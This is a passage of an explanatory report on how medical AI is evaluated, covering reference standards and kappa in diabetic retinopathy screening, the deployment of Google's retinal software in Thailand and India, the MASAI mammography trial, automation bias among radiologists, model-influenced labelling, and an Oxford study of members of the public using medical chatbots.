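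Adjudication is probably the best of the three methods, but the specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed. If all three had overlooked the same haemorrhage, the photograph would still have been labelled healthy. Discussion also can't recover information that a flat photograph doesn't contain. Krause and colleagues had to infer macular oedema from hard exudates, which are deposits visible in the photograph, although a proper diagnosis generally needs a scan or a stereoscopic picture.

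### What kappa measures

Researchers often defend a reference standard by reporting how well the graders agreed. The raw percentage flatters them, because when most eyes are healthy, two people who nearly always write "healthy" will agree most of the time without looking very hard. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

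A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Suppose graders A and B each read the same 100 photographs:

| | B refers | B does not refer |
|---|---|---|
| **A refers** | 15 | 5 |
| **A does not refer** | 5 | 75 |

They agree on 90 photographs, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each refers 20% of patients. By chance, both would refer the same patient 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would clear the same patient 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

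For a five-step scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Krause and colleagues note that earlier studies of retinopathy graders found kappas between 0.40 and 0.65.

The formula does not include the patient's actual condition. If A and B both missed a haemorrhage in ten of the 75 people they both cleared, kappa would still be 0.69.

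The Krause data contain a real example of this. If the five grades are reduced to "refer" or "don't refer", the majority vote and the final consensus agree on 1,778 of the 1,813 photographs (98%), and kappa, by the formula above, is 0.90. On the full scale, the weighted kappa was 0.91. That is strong agreement, yet the majority vote missed one in eight of the patients who needed a referral. Agreement is high mostly because so many of the eyes were healthy.

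Researchers sometimes rely too heavily on kappa. In a study of Indian public clinics, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, 2025) had two people grade every photograph, and a senior expert reviewed those on which the two disagreed about whether disease was present. One grader agreed well with the expert, with a kappa of 0.85, so the team used that grader's answers as the reference standard for all the photographs. If both graders had made the same mistake about a photograph, the expert would not have seen it.

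### How a disputed answer changes the error rate

Errors in the reference standard affect the software's measured accuracy. A perfect system would give the final consensus answer on all 1,813 photographs. If it were tested against the majority vote instead, it would find 185 of the vote's 195 positives, for a measured sensitivity of 94.9%. It would also refer 25 patients whom the vote had cleared, and these would count as false alarms. In total, 35 of the graders' mistakes would be counted as the system's errors.

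The reverse case is more worrying for a buyer. A system that always matched the majority vote would score 100% against it while missing 25 of the 210 patients who needed a referral. Software trained on labels from similar graders is likely to copy at least some of their mistakes.

More generally, suppose the software is wrong about a share *s* of patients and the reference standard about a share *r*. For a yes-or-no decision, if their mistakes are unrelated, then:

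measured error = *s* × (1 − *r*) + *r* × (1 − *s*)

If the software and the graders are each wrong about 2% of patients, and their errors are independent, the measured error is 3.9%, about double the true rate. If they are wrong about exactly the same patients, the measured error is zero. A disputed reference standard can therefore make a system look worse or better than it is, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone. This matters little for a system that is wrong a third of the time, but it matters a great deal when a developer claims to match specialists to within a percentage point or two.

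Krause and colleagues also scored the 2016 network against both standards. Its AUC for moderate or worse disease was 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the consensus. Their improved network scored 0.986 against both. The improvement was therefore 0.034 measured against the vote and 0.044 against the consensus, so a team that relied on the vote would have underestimated its progress.

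### Eleven clinics

By late 2018 Google had a well-tested model and a European safety mark that Thailand accepted. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the model. Emma Beede, a Google researcher who studies how people use the company's products, describes the method in more detail in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020). Over eight months her team regularly visited 11 clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, where they watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them. Researchers can use this kind of study to learn why a photograph is bad, though not to measure sensitivity.

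The software rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade, MIT Technology Review reported. Google had trained the model on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a certain standard, to reduce the risk of wrong answers. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Some wasted time retaking or editing rejected images, and they were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in one.

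Slow internet connections also delayed screening. The software ran on remote computers, so clinics had to upload every image. This took 60 to 90 seconds per image, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and sometimes the connection failed altogether. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning, and that the clinic could screen only ten of them in the first two hours.

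At first, the study's rules required every patient with an ungradable photograph to see an eye specialist, which meant another day off work and a trip to another clinic. After seeing this, the team changed the rules so that a specialist first reviewed the photograph and the patient's medical records to decide whether the trip was necessary. Fewer patients then made unnecessary trips, although the model's accuracy had not changed.

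Some nurses liked the system. Beede and colleagues found that most nurses could tell whether an eye was abnormal but not how severe the disease was, and they hoped to learn from the software's grades. Others wanted evidence to show doctors who dismissed their readings. "They don't believe us," one said. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the tool.

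### Counting the photographs that get no result

A developer can report high accuracy even when many patients get no result, because the usual figures leave out rejected photographs. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have serious disease. The software rejects 21% of photographs, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 95% on those it accepts. For simplicity, assume each patient has one photograph and the software rejects photographs of sick and healthy people at the same rate.

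| | With disease (100) | Without disease (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 75 | 675 |
| Wrong result | 4 | 36 |
| No result | 21 | 189 |

The reported accuracy is 750 out of 790, or 95%. But only 750 of the 1,000 people who came got a correct result, which is 75%:

share with a correct result = share of photographs accepted × accuracy on those photographs = 0.79 × 0.95 = 0.75

Rejecting photographs adds to specialists' workload and can leave disease undetected, although rejections are usually considered safe because the clinic refers those patients to a specialist. If all of them go, specialists see 96 of the 100 people with disease, but also 225 people without it, and Thailand bought the software because it had too few specialists. Some patients won't go, and if half of the 21 sick people with rejected photographs skip the appointment, ten or eleven cases remain undetected, more than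 twice the four the software missed.

So a rejection should count as a failure of the system, even when the model was right to refuse, because the system was meant to give patients a result during their visit. Knowing whether the cause was a bright room, a hurried nurse or a strict threshold helps in repairing the system, but the patient still has no result. A developer can also raise the accuracy on accepted photographs by rejecting more of the difficult ones, so a buyer should ask for the rejection rate alongside any accuracy figure.

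### The national programme

Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system at nine primary care sites in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Patients received the software's result and referral advice during the visit, unlike in a silent trial. The analysis covered 7,651 patients.

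Specialists did two separate jobs. Regional retina specialists, the "over-readers", checked every photograph as a safety measure. A different panel set the reference standard by adjudication, and Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, specify that it consisted of three retina specialists certified in the United States. The researchers could therefore score the software and the people checking it against the same answers. For vision-threatening disease (severe or proliferative retinopathy, or macular oedema), the results were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

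| | Software | Over-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% (87.1–95.0) | 84.8% (79.4–90.0) |
| Specificity | 95.4% (94.1–96.7) | 95.5% (94.1–96.7) |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% (73.8–84.3) | 75.6% (69.8–81.1) |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), and specificity was about equal. This is good evidence that the software reads photographs from ordinary Thai clinics at least as well as local specialists.

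The over-readers, who serve as the safety measure, missed about 15% of the serious cases. If their misses were independent of the software's, only about 1.3% of serious cases would get past both (0.086 × 0.152). But a faint haemorrhage in a blurred picture is hard for both the software and a person to detect, so the real figure is probably higher. A health ministry needs to know how many of the software's misses the over-readers catch, and it can't work that out from the two sensitivities. That number may also depend on whether the over-readers see the software's grade before forming their own opinion, a problem that researchers have studied more closely in mammography.

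The programme referred 2,412 patients, or 31.5%. That figure combines referrals for retinopathy, macular oedema, poor eyesight and ungradable photographs, so it doesn't show how many were referred only because the software could not grade their photographs. The study also excluded anyone for whom a nurse could not get a photograph of either eye.

The 2020 and 2022 papers probably describe much the same deployment, so the 2022 results are not clear evidence that the problems found in 2020 had been fixed. Beede's team did its fieldwork alongside a study of the system's performance in clinics, and the national study had been running for more than a year when her paper came out. The clearest change was the rule about ungradable photographs. After the fieldwork, Google also began workshops in which nurses, camera operators and specialists designed new procedures for future sites. The results differ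 mostly because the 2022 study measured how many grades were correct, while Beede's team observed what it took to get a grade.

Yuan and Lee list slow internet connections and trouble with cameras and operators among the practical problems still unsolved in 2022. They describe the expected benefits, such as more patients turning up for their referrals, as "implied but unproven". They also point out that the programme's regular graders are not retina specialists, so the results might be worse if those graders did the checking.

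### Larger numbers, and the same two problems

Hassidim and Chou (2026) of Google say in *Google Research at The Check Up* that the company and its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have provided more than a million screenings. This is the company's own count, and it measures use rather than accuracy.

The best evidence on accuracy at that scale comes from southern India, where the software had screened about 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, sampled photographs from 4,537 patients at 45 sites and had American ophthalmologists grade them. On gradable photographs, the software's sensitivity for severe or proliferative disease was 97.0% and its specificity was 96.4%. But the software rejected 20.9% of the photographs, close to the share it rejected in Thailand several years earlier. The ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%, so they could read at least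 351 photographs that the software rejected.

The ophthalmologists found 146 severe or proliferative cases. The published percentages imply that the software labelled about 129 of these correctly, called 4 moderate and gave no grade to about 13. Counting the ungraded cases as failures lowers the sensitivity from 97% to about 88%. All 146 cases still led to a referral, because the clinics also refer patients with moderate disease or ungradable photographs. The software rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60, against 14.9% from younger people. The study excluded photographs on which the ophthalmologists could not agree. These are likely to be the hard ones, so the accuracy figures are probably slightly too high.

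Duggal and colleagues tried three other commercial systems on 250 patients in northern India, and their specificities ranged from 14% to 96%. One system reported retinopathy in 89% of eyes, compared with 27% under the reference standard. The team chose the best of the three, asked its maker for improvements and installed it at a rural health centre in Punjab. To avoid bad photographs, they sealed the windows of a room and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes to widen their pupils.

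This system had the opposite fault from Google's and rejected too few images. Human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of them in patients with cataracts, but the software rejected only four. A low rejection rate is not a good sign if the software is grading images that people can't read. The software also found only 9 of 34 cases of macular oedema.

Few studies follow patients further than this. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) found 36 approved products for analysing eye images in Europe, Australia and the United States. Seven had no published evidence of their performance. There were 131 studies of the other 29, but the software affected patients' care in only 11 of those studies.

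Duggal's team telephoned the 64 people the Punjab clinic had referred. Only nine had acted on the advice, and five of those nine had gone to a facility with no eye care. The most common reason people gave for not going was the harvest.

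## Mammography with AI: testing the reader and the machine together

In the Thai eye-screening programme, specialists checked the software's grades, but the two measured sensitivities did not show how many of the software's misses the specialists would catch. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in breast screening.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each one because a single reader misses too many cancers. If a mammogram looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so hospitals would like software to take over part of the reading. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to do that. The software can replace one of the two radiologists, sort mammograms by risk before anyone reads them, or advise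 a radiologist while she decides. Sorting and advising can both change her decision, so a test of the software alone leaves out part of the system.

### Why two accuracies don't give a third

Suppose 100 women have breast cancer. The software on its own would find 80 of the cancers, and a radiologist on her own would also find 80. How many they find together depends on whether they miss the same cancers, and on what the radiologist does when the software disagrees with her:

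cancers found together = found by both + *a* × found only by the software + *k* × found only by the radiologist

Here *a* is the share of the software's correct flags that she accepts when she would have missed the cancer herself, and *k* is the share of her own correct findings that she keeps when the software flags nothing. For simplicity, we assume she always reports a cancer that both would have found.

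| | Misses always coincide | Misses are independent | Misses never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would find | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Only the software would find | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Only the radiologist would find | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Neither would find | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| **Found together, good judge (*a* = *k* = 75%)** | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| **Found together, always follows the software** | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| **Found together, poor judge (*a* = *k* = 25%)** | 80 | 72 | 70 |

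A radiologist and software that each find 80% of cancers can together find anywhere from 70% to 90%. If the radiologist always follows the software, her review adds nothing. If she tends to defer to the software when she is right and overrule it when she is wrong, the two together do worse than either would alone.

A hospital could avoid relying on the radiologist's judgement by recalling every woman whom either she or the software flags. If their misses were independent, this would find 96 of the 100 cancers. But if each also wrongly flagged 3% of healthy women, independently of the other, the hospital would recall almost 6% of them.

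*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compares software with radiologists on past mammograms that included 1,254 cancers. At the same specificity, the software found 68.3% of the cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6%, but they did not miss all the same cancers. The software gave its highest score to 122 of the 305 cancers that screening had missed, and a lower score to 69 of the 949 that screening had caught. A radiologist working well with the software could therefore do better than either alone. This would be difficult, though, because about 9% of the women without cancer also got the highest score, and the radiologist would have to find the missed cancers within this much larger group.

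The measured gains from radiologists using AI can be modest even when the software is very good. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a model that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists on its own. When radiologists used it as an aid, their sensitivity rose from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers should treat medical AI as something done to a patient and measure how the decisions it changes affect health. A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure this.

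### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The largest such trial in breast screening is MASAI, short for Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence. It took place at four sites in southwest Sweden, within the national screening programme, and enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 who came for screening, only 172 opted out. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure:

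1. A radiographer took the mammogram. A computer then assigned the woman at random to AI-supported reading or to ordinary double reading without AI. Neither she nor the radiographer knew which.
2. In the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7) gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker had calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of mammograms would get each score.
3. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10.
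4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious spots, but these stayed hidden at first, and the radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of the reading.
5. The program labelled the riskiest 1% of mammograms "10H". The instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
6. In both groups, a radiologist could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

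Sixteen radiologists took part, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 mammograms a year. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so that the better readers would not read mostly for one group.

Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score early to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists who know that cancer is rare at low scores and common at high scores should recall fewer healthy women with low scores and look harder at mammograms with high scores.

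The same knowledge could also do harm. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor quoted in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. In MASAI, if the software wrongly scored a cancer as 3, a single radiologist would read the mammogram with good reason to expect nothing there. Under the old system, two radiologists would have read it without that hint.

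### Cancers found, false alarms and readings

| | AI-supported reading (53,043 women) | Double reading (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group detected cancer at a 29% higher rate (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The number of false positives was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial measured workload in readings rather than hours, so the time saved could be more or less than 44%.

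The low number of false positives depended on radiologists often overruling the software. The software gave 3,800 women (7.2% of the group) a score of 10, but the clinics recalled only 2.1% of the group. Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women labelled 10H, though they were supposed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. A hospital using the same software with radiologists who were less willing to overrule it could recall far more healthy women.

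The software gave no score for 368 women in the AI group, or 0.7%. They got ordinary double reading, and the researchers rightly still counted them in the AI group. That share is far smaller than the fifth of photographs that Google's retinal software rejected.

The increase in detection was about 20% in the analysis of the first 80,000 women and 29% by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists got used to the software and trusted it more as they saw their recalls confirmed, but chance could also account for a change of that size. If trust did grow, the trial was testing radiologists whose reading changed as it went on. More trust can also make it harder for them to overrule a wrong score.

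### Why interval cancers matter

A count of the cancers found at screening has two large gaps. It doesn't include the cancers that screening missed, because women who get the all-clear don't have biopsies. It also doesn't separate useful discoveries from harmful ones. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman who learns she has one may have unnecessary surgery. Doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis. The 76 extra cancers in the AI group could have been mostly early catches or mostly overdiagnosis.

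An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew later. Because MASAI assigned women at random, new cancers should have been about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers would mean that one way of reading missed more. These misses also matter most, because interval cancers are typically more aggressive, as Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

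Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported results after two years of follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The AI group had 82 interval cancers (1.55 per 1,000 women), and the standard double reading group had 93 (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. In a group of this size, that interval corresponds to a range from about 33 fewer interval cancers with AI to about 17 more.

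MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is acceptably close to the old one. The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported reading would pass if they could rule out a rise in interval cancers of 20% or more. The top of the range was an 18% rise, so it narrowly passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be luck (p = 0.41).

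*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, describes the 12% reduction as non-significant, which is more accurate than some of the publicity. Lund University promised fewer missed cancers in its headline, and a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant. The result is still strong, because the radiologists did little more than half the usual number of readings and the trial found no sign that they missed more cancers.

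The number of interval cancers also indicates that most of the 76 extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years. If all of them would otherwise have caused symptoms within that time, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval the difference is only 33. Many of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when they were larger, and some might never have caused harm.

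The types of cancer are mixed evidence on whether the extra 76 were caught early. Fifty-three were invasive, meaning that they had begun to grow into the surrounding tissue. The least dangerous kind of non-invasive cancer did not increase, with three cases in each group. But the largest rise among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. The next round of screening should help answer the question, because if the extra cancers were caught early, it should find more cancers among the women who had ordinary double reading.

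Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5% and 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

The improvement in sensitivity is weaker evidence of benefit than it seems, because most of it comes from the extra detections, which raise sensitivity whether or not they help anyone. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%.

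The interval cancers in the AI group looked less dangerous. Fewer were larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), and fewer were of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The researchers described these differences but did not test them statistically. Nobody yet knows whether AI-supported reading changes the number of women who die.

### Other software and other countries

MASAI tested one version of one program, on one manufacturer's mammography machines, with mostly experienced radiologists in a country where recalls are rare. When its final results came out in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

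It also tested a whole procedure, so its results don't show how much of the benefit came from the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk mammograms. The procedure may matter as much as the software. Hernström and colleagues cite two studies, from Sweden and Hungary, in which one radiologist working with AI found only 4% to 5% more cancers than two radiologists without it. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

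Software also changes faster than trials finish. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did not improve on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%).

Settings chosen on past mammograms may not suit new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's mammography software in Britain's National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% compared with 43.7%) and slightly lower specificity. Researchers then ran a silent trial on live mammograms at 12 sites. These differed enough from the past mammograms that the researchers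 had to recalibrate the software's threshold.

### Wrong suggestions on purpose

A trial like MASAI shows how a team performs overall, but software errors are too scattered to show clearly how readers respond to each one. In an experiment, researchers can control how many errors readers see. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers had made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

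| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Radiologists in that group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was. In a clinic, following such suggestions could lead to unnecessary recalls.

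The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighting the two columns by that split gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, like the poor judge in the earlier example.

These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic, because 30% is a high rate of wrong suggestions and a radiologist who is one category off has not necessarily missed a cancer. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the inexperienced group would have been right about 77% of the time. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they did not compare these readings with readings done without AI. It is therefore unclear how many of the 12 mammograms the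 radiologists would have got wrong anyway.

### The same mammograms, with and without AI

A later British experiment filled that gap. For *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten National Health Service readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without help. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had chosen cases for which they already knew the program's results, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 healthy women it wrongly flagged.

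On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, so they still found only about 55% of the cancers they could find alone. This fraction corresponds to *k* in the earlier formula. If misses are independent, as in the middle column of the table, a radiologist with that *k* would have to accept at least 45% of the software's correct flags to find as many cancers as she would without it.

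The false alarms had the opposite effect. Without AI, the readers correctly cleared a median of 21% of these healthy women, and with AI they cleared 39%, even though the program had marked something on every mammogram. In one example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers wrongly marked a spot on a healthy mammogram when they read it alone. Only two did so with AI, when the program displayed marks with suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers, or the marks may have drawn their attention away from other areas. These readers seem to have dismissed weak marks well but struggled to find cancers that the program hadn't marked.

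The researchers therefore advise software makers to concentrate on missing fewer cancers, since a reader may catch a false alarm. This could slow reading if it means more marks. Mammograms with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

This was a small pilot study, and every reader read the mammograms without AI first, so practice or memory may have affected the second round. Nearly a quarter of the mammograms showed cancers that the software had missed, a far larger share than any clinic would see. The experiment is good evidence that a missing mark can lead an experienced reader to abandon a correct finding, but it can't show whether the software would do more good than harm in routine screening.

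Most trials suggest that clinicians do better with AI than without it. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 58 trials that compared the two. In 46, the assisted clinicians did significantly better on the main measure, and in ten there was no significant difference. These results probably overstate the benefit, because disappointing trials are less likely to be published and most of the trials in the review took place at a single centre. The results are compatible with automation bias, because a reader who follows the software too readily can still do better with it than without it if it is right most of the time.

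### What might help

Experience is the most obvious protection, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Their result comes from only 30 readings in each condition, so it is weak evidence that experts are immune, especially since the experts in both mammography experiments were not immune.

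Thomas Dratsch has suggested showing radiologists how confident the software is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not test any of these. In MASAI, the software's marks were hidden until the radiologist had looked at the mammogram. The trial had no third group that saw the marks immediately, so it can't show that the delay helped.

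A warning can also make radiologists distrust the AI too much. Five radiology societies, in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, question the assumption that a person and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. They describe both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject the machine's information. A radiologist who distrusts the software may keep more of her own correct findings (a higher *k*) but reject more of its correct flags (a lower *a*). Tests of a countermeasure therefore have to measure both, for example by recording the reader's opinion before and after she sees the AI output.

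Another simple idea is to tell people that a suggestion comes from an AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. The label did not notably change how helpful the crowdworkers found the suggestions, and they still adopted most of them.

### When the answer key comes from the model

That finding was a small part of a study about reference standards. Tallam described the experiment in the Hindustan Times as a warning against letting reviewers approve a model's drafts.

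Schroeder and colleagues asked workers to choose which of 20 labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism", applied to each of 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccines. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model, which they could accept or change. The suggestions were either listed under the quotation or already highlighted on the screen. Including a second set of conversations from Boston, 410 people took part.

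Without suggestions, 40% of the labels overlapped with those chosen by GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in the main experiment. With GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%. The suggestions did not save time, perhaps partly because the workers also had to rate them.

The researchers then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. They used F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when a model finds more of the quotations that deserve a label and adds the label to fewer that don't. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. The model's answers were the same in both cases, and people had reviewed every label in both sets.

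The suggestions seem much more likely to have moved people towards whichever answer they saw than to have improved the labels. Some improvement was possible, because the task was subjective and GPT-4 might have pointed out things that crowdworkers, who are not experts, had overlooked. But the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Llama, a model from Meta, and Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when they marked it against labels that it had influenced. The two models disagreed a good deal, with an F1 of 0.62 between them, so better labels would not easily explain why each model did so well against the labels it had influenced.

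Measuring agreement between reviewers won't expose the problem and may hide it, because reviewers who accept the same suggestion also agree with one another, which raises measures such as kappa. In this study, the overlap between GPT-4's labels and the labels all five workers chose was 8% without suggestions and 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. Schroeder and colleagues did not test specialists, who might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers, but the mammography experiments are not encouraging.

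MASAI had a better standard for judging whether a result was correct, because a laboratory examined tissue from a biopsy or operation to decide whether a woman had cancer. But the software influenced which women had a biopsy. Cancers discovered later provided a check on that influence, since a woman who finds a lump will see a doctor whatever score the software gave her mammogram two years before.

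Text usually has no equivalent of a biopsy or a later symptom to confirm the right answer, so testers who want an independent answer key need people to write it before they see the model's answer. Among the New York quotations, unaided workers found four in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19.

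## Medical chatbots: exam scores, simulated patients and real users

Unlike a program that reads mammograms, which receives the whole image, a medical chatbot receives only what its user types, and a sick person may not know which symptoms matter. Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and healthcare providers are exploring whether the models could advise the public. But exam questions include a complete description of the patient. Researchers at the University of Oxford tested what happens when members of the public have to supply the description themselves.

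### Ten scenarios and seven doctors

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults to play patients in ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a level of care, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that led to that choice.

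Doctors set the reference standard in two stages. Three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the right service. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers merged their lists. This standard was generous, because a participant needed to name only one condition that any of the four doctors had listed.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

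### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
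| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop, of 29 percentage points for GPT-4o, happened mostly because participants did not give the chatbot the information it needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message described only part of the problem, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the chatbot little room to suggest anything else.

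The chatbots also made mistakes. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the patient's illness. Another recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two gave correct suggestions at first, then added wrong ones as the participant provided more details.

In one example, two people told GPT-4o about symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of a bleed. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency because the messages were otherwise very similar. A doctor would have asked the second person whether the headache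 came on suddenly, so GPT-4o's failure to ask was at least part of the problem.

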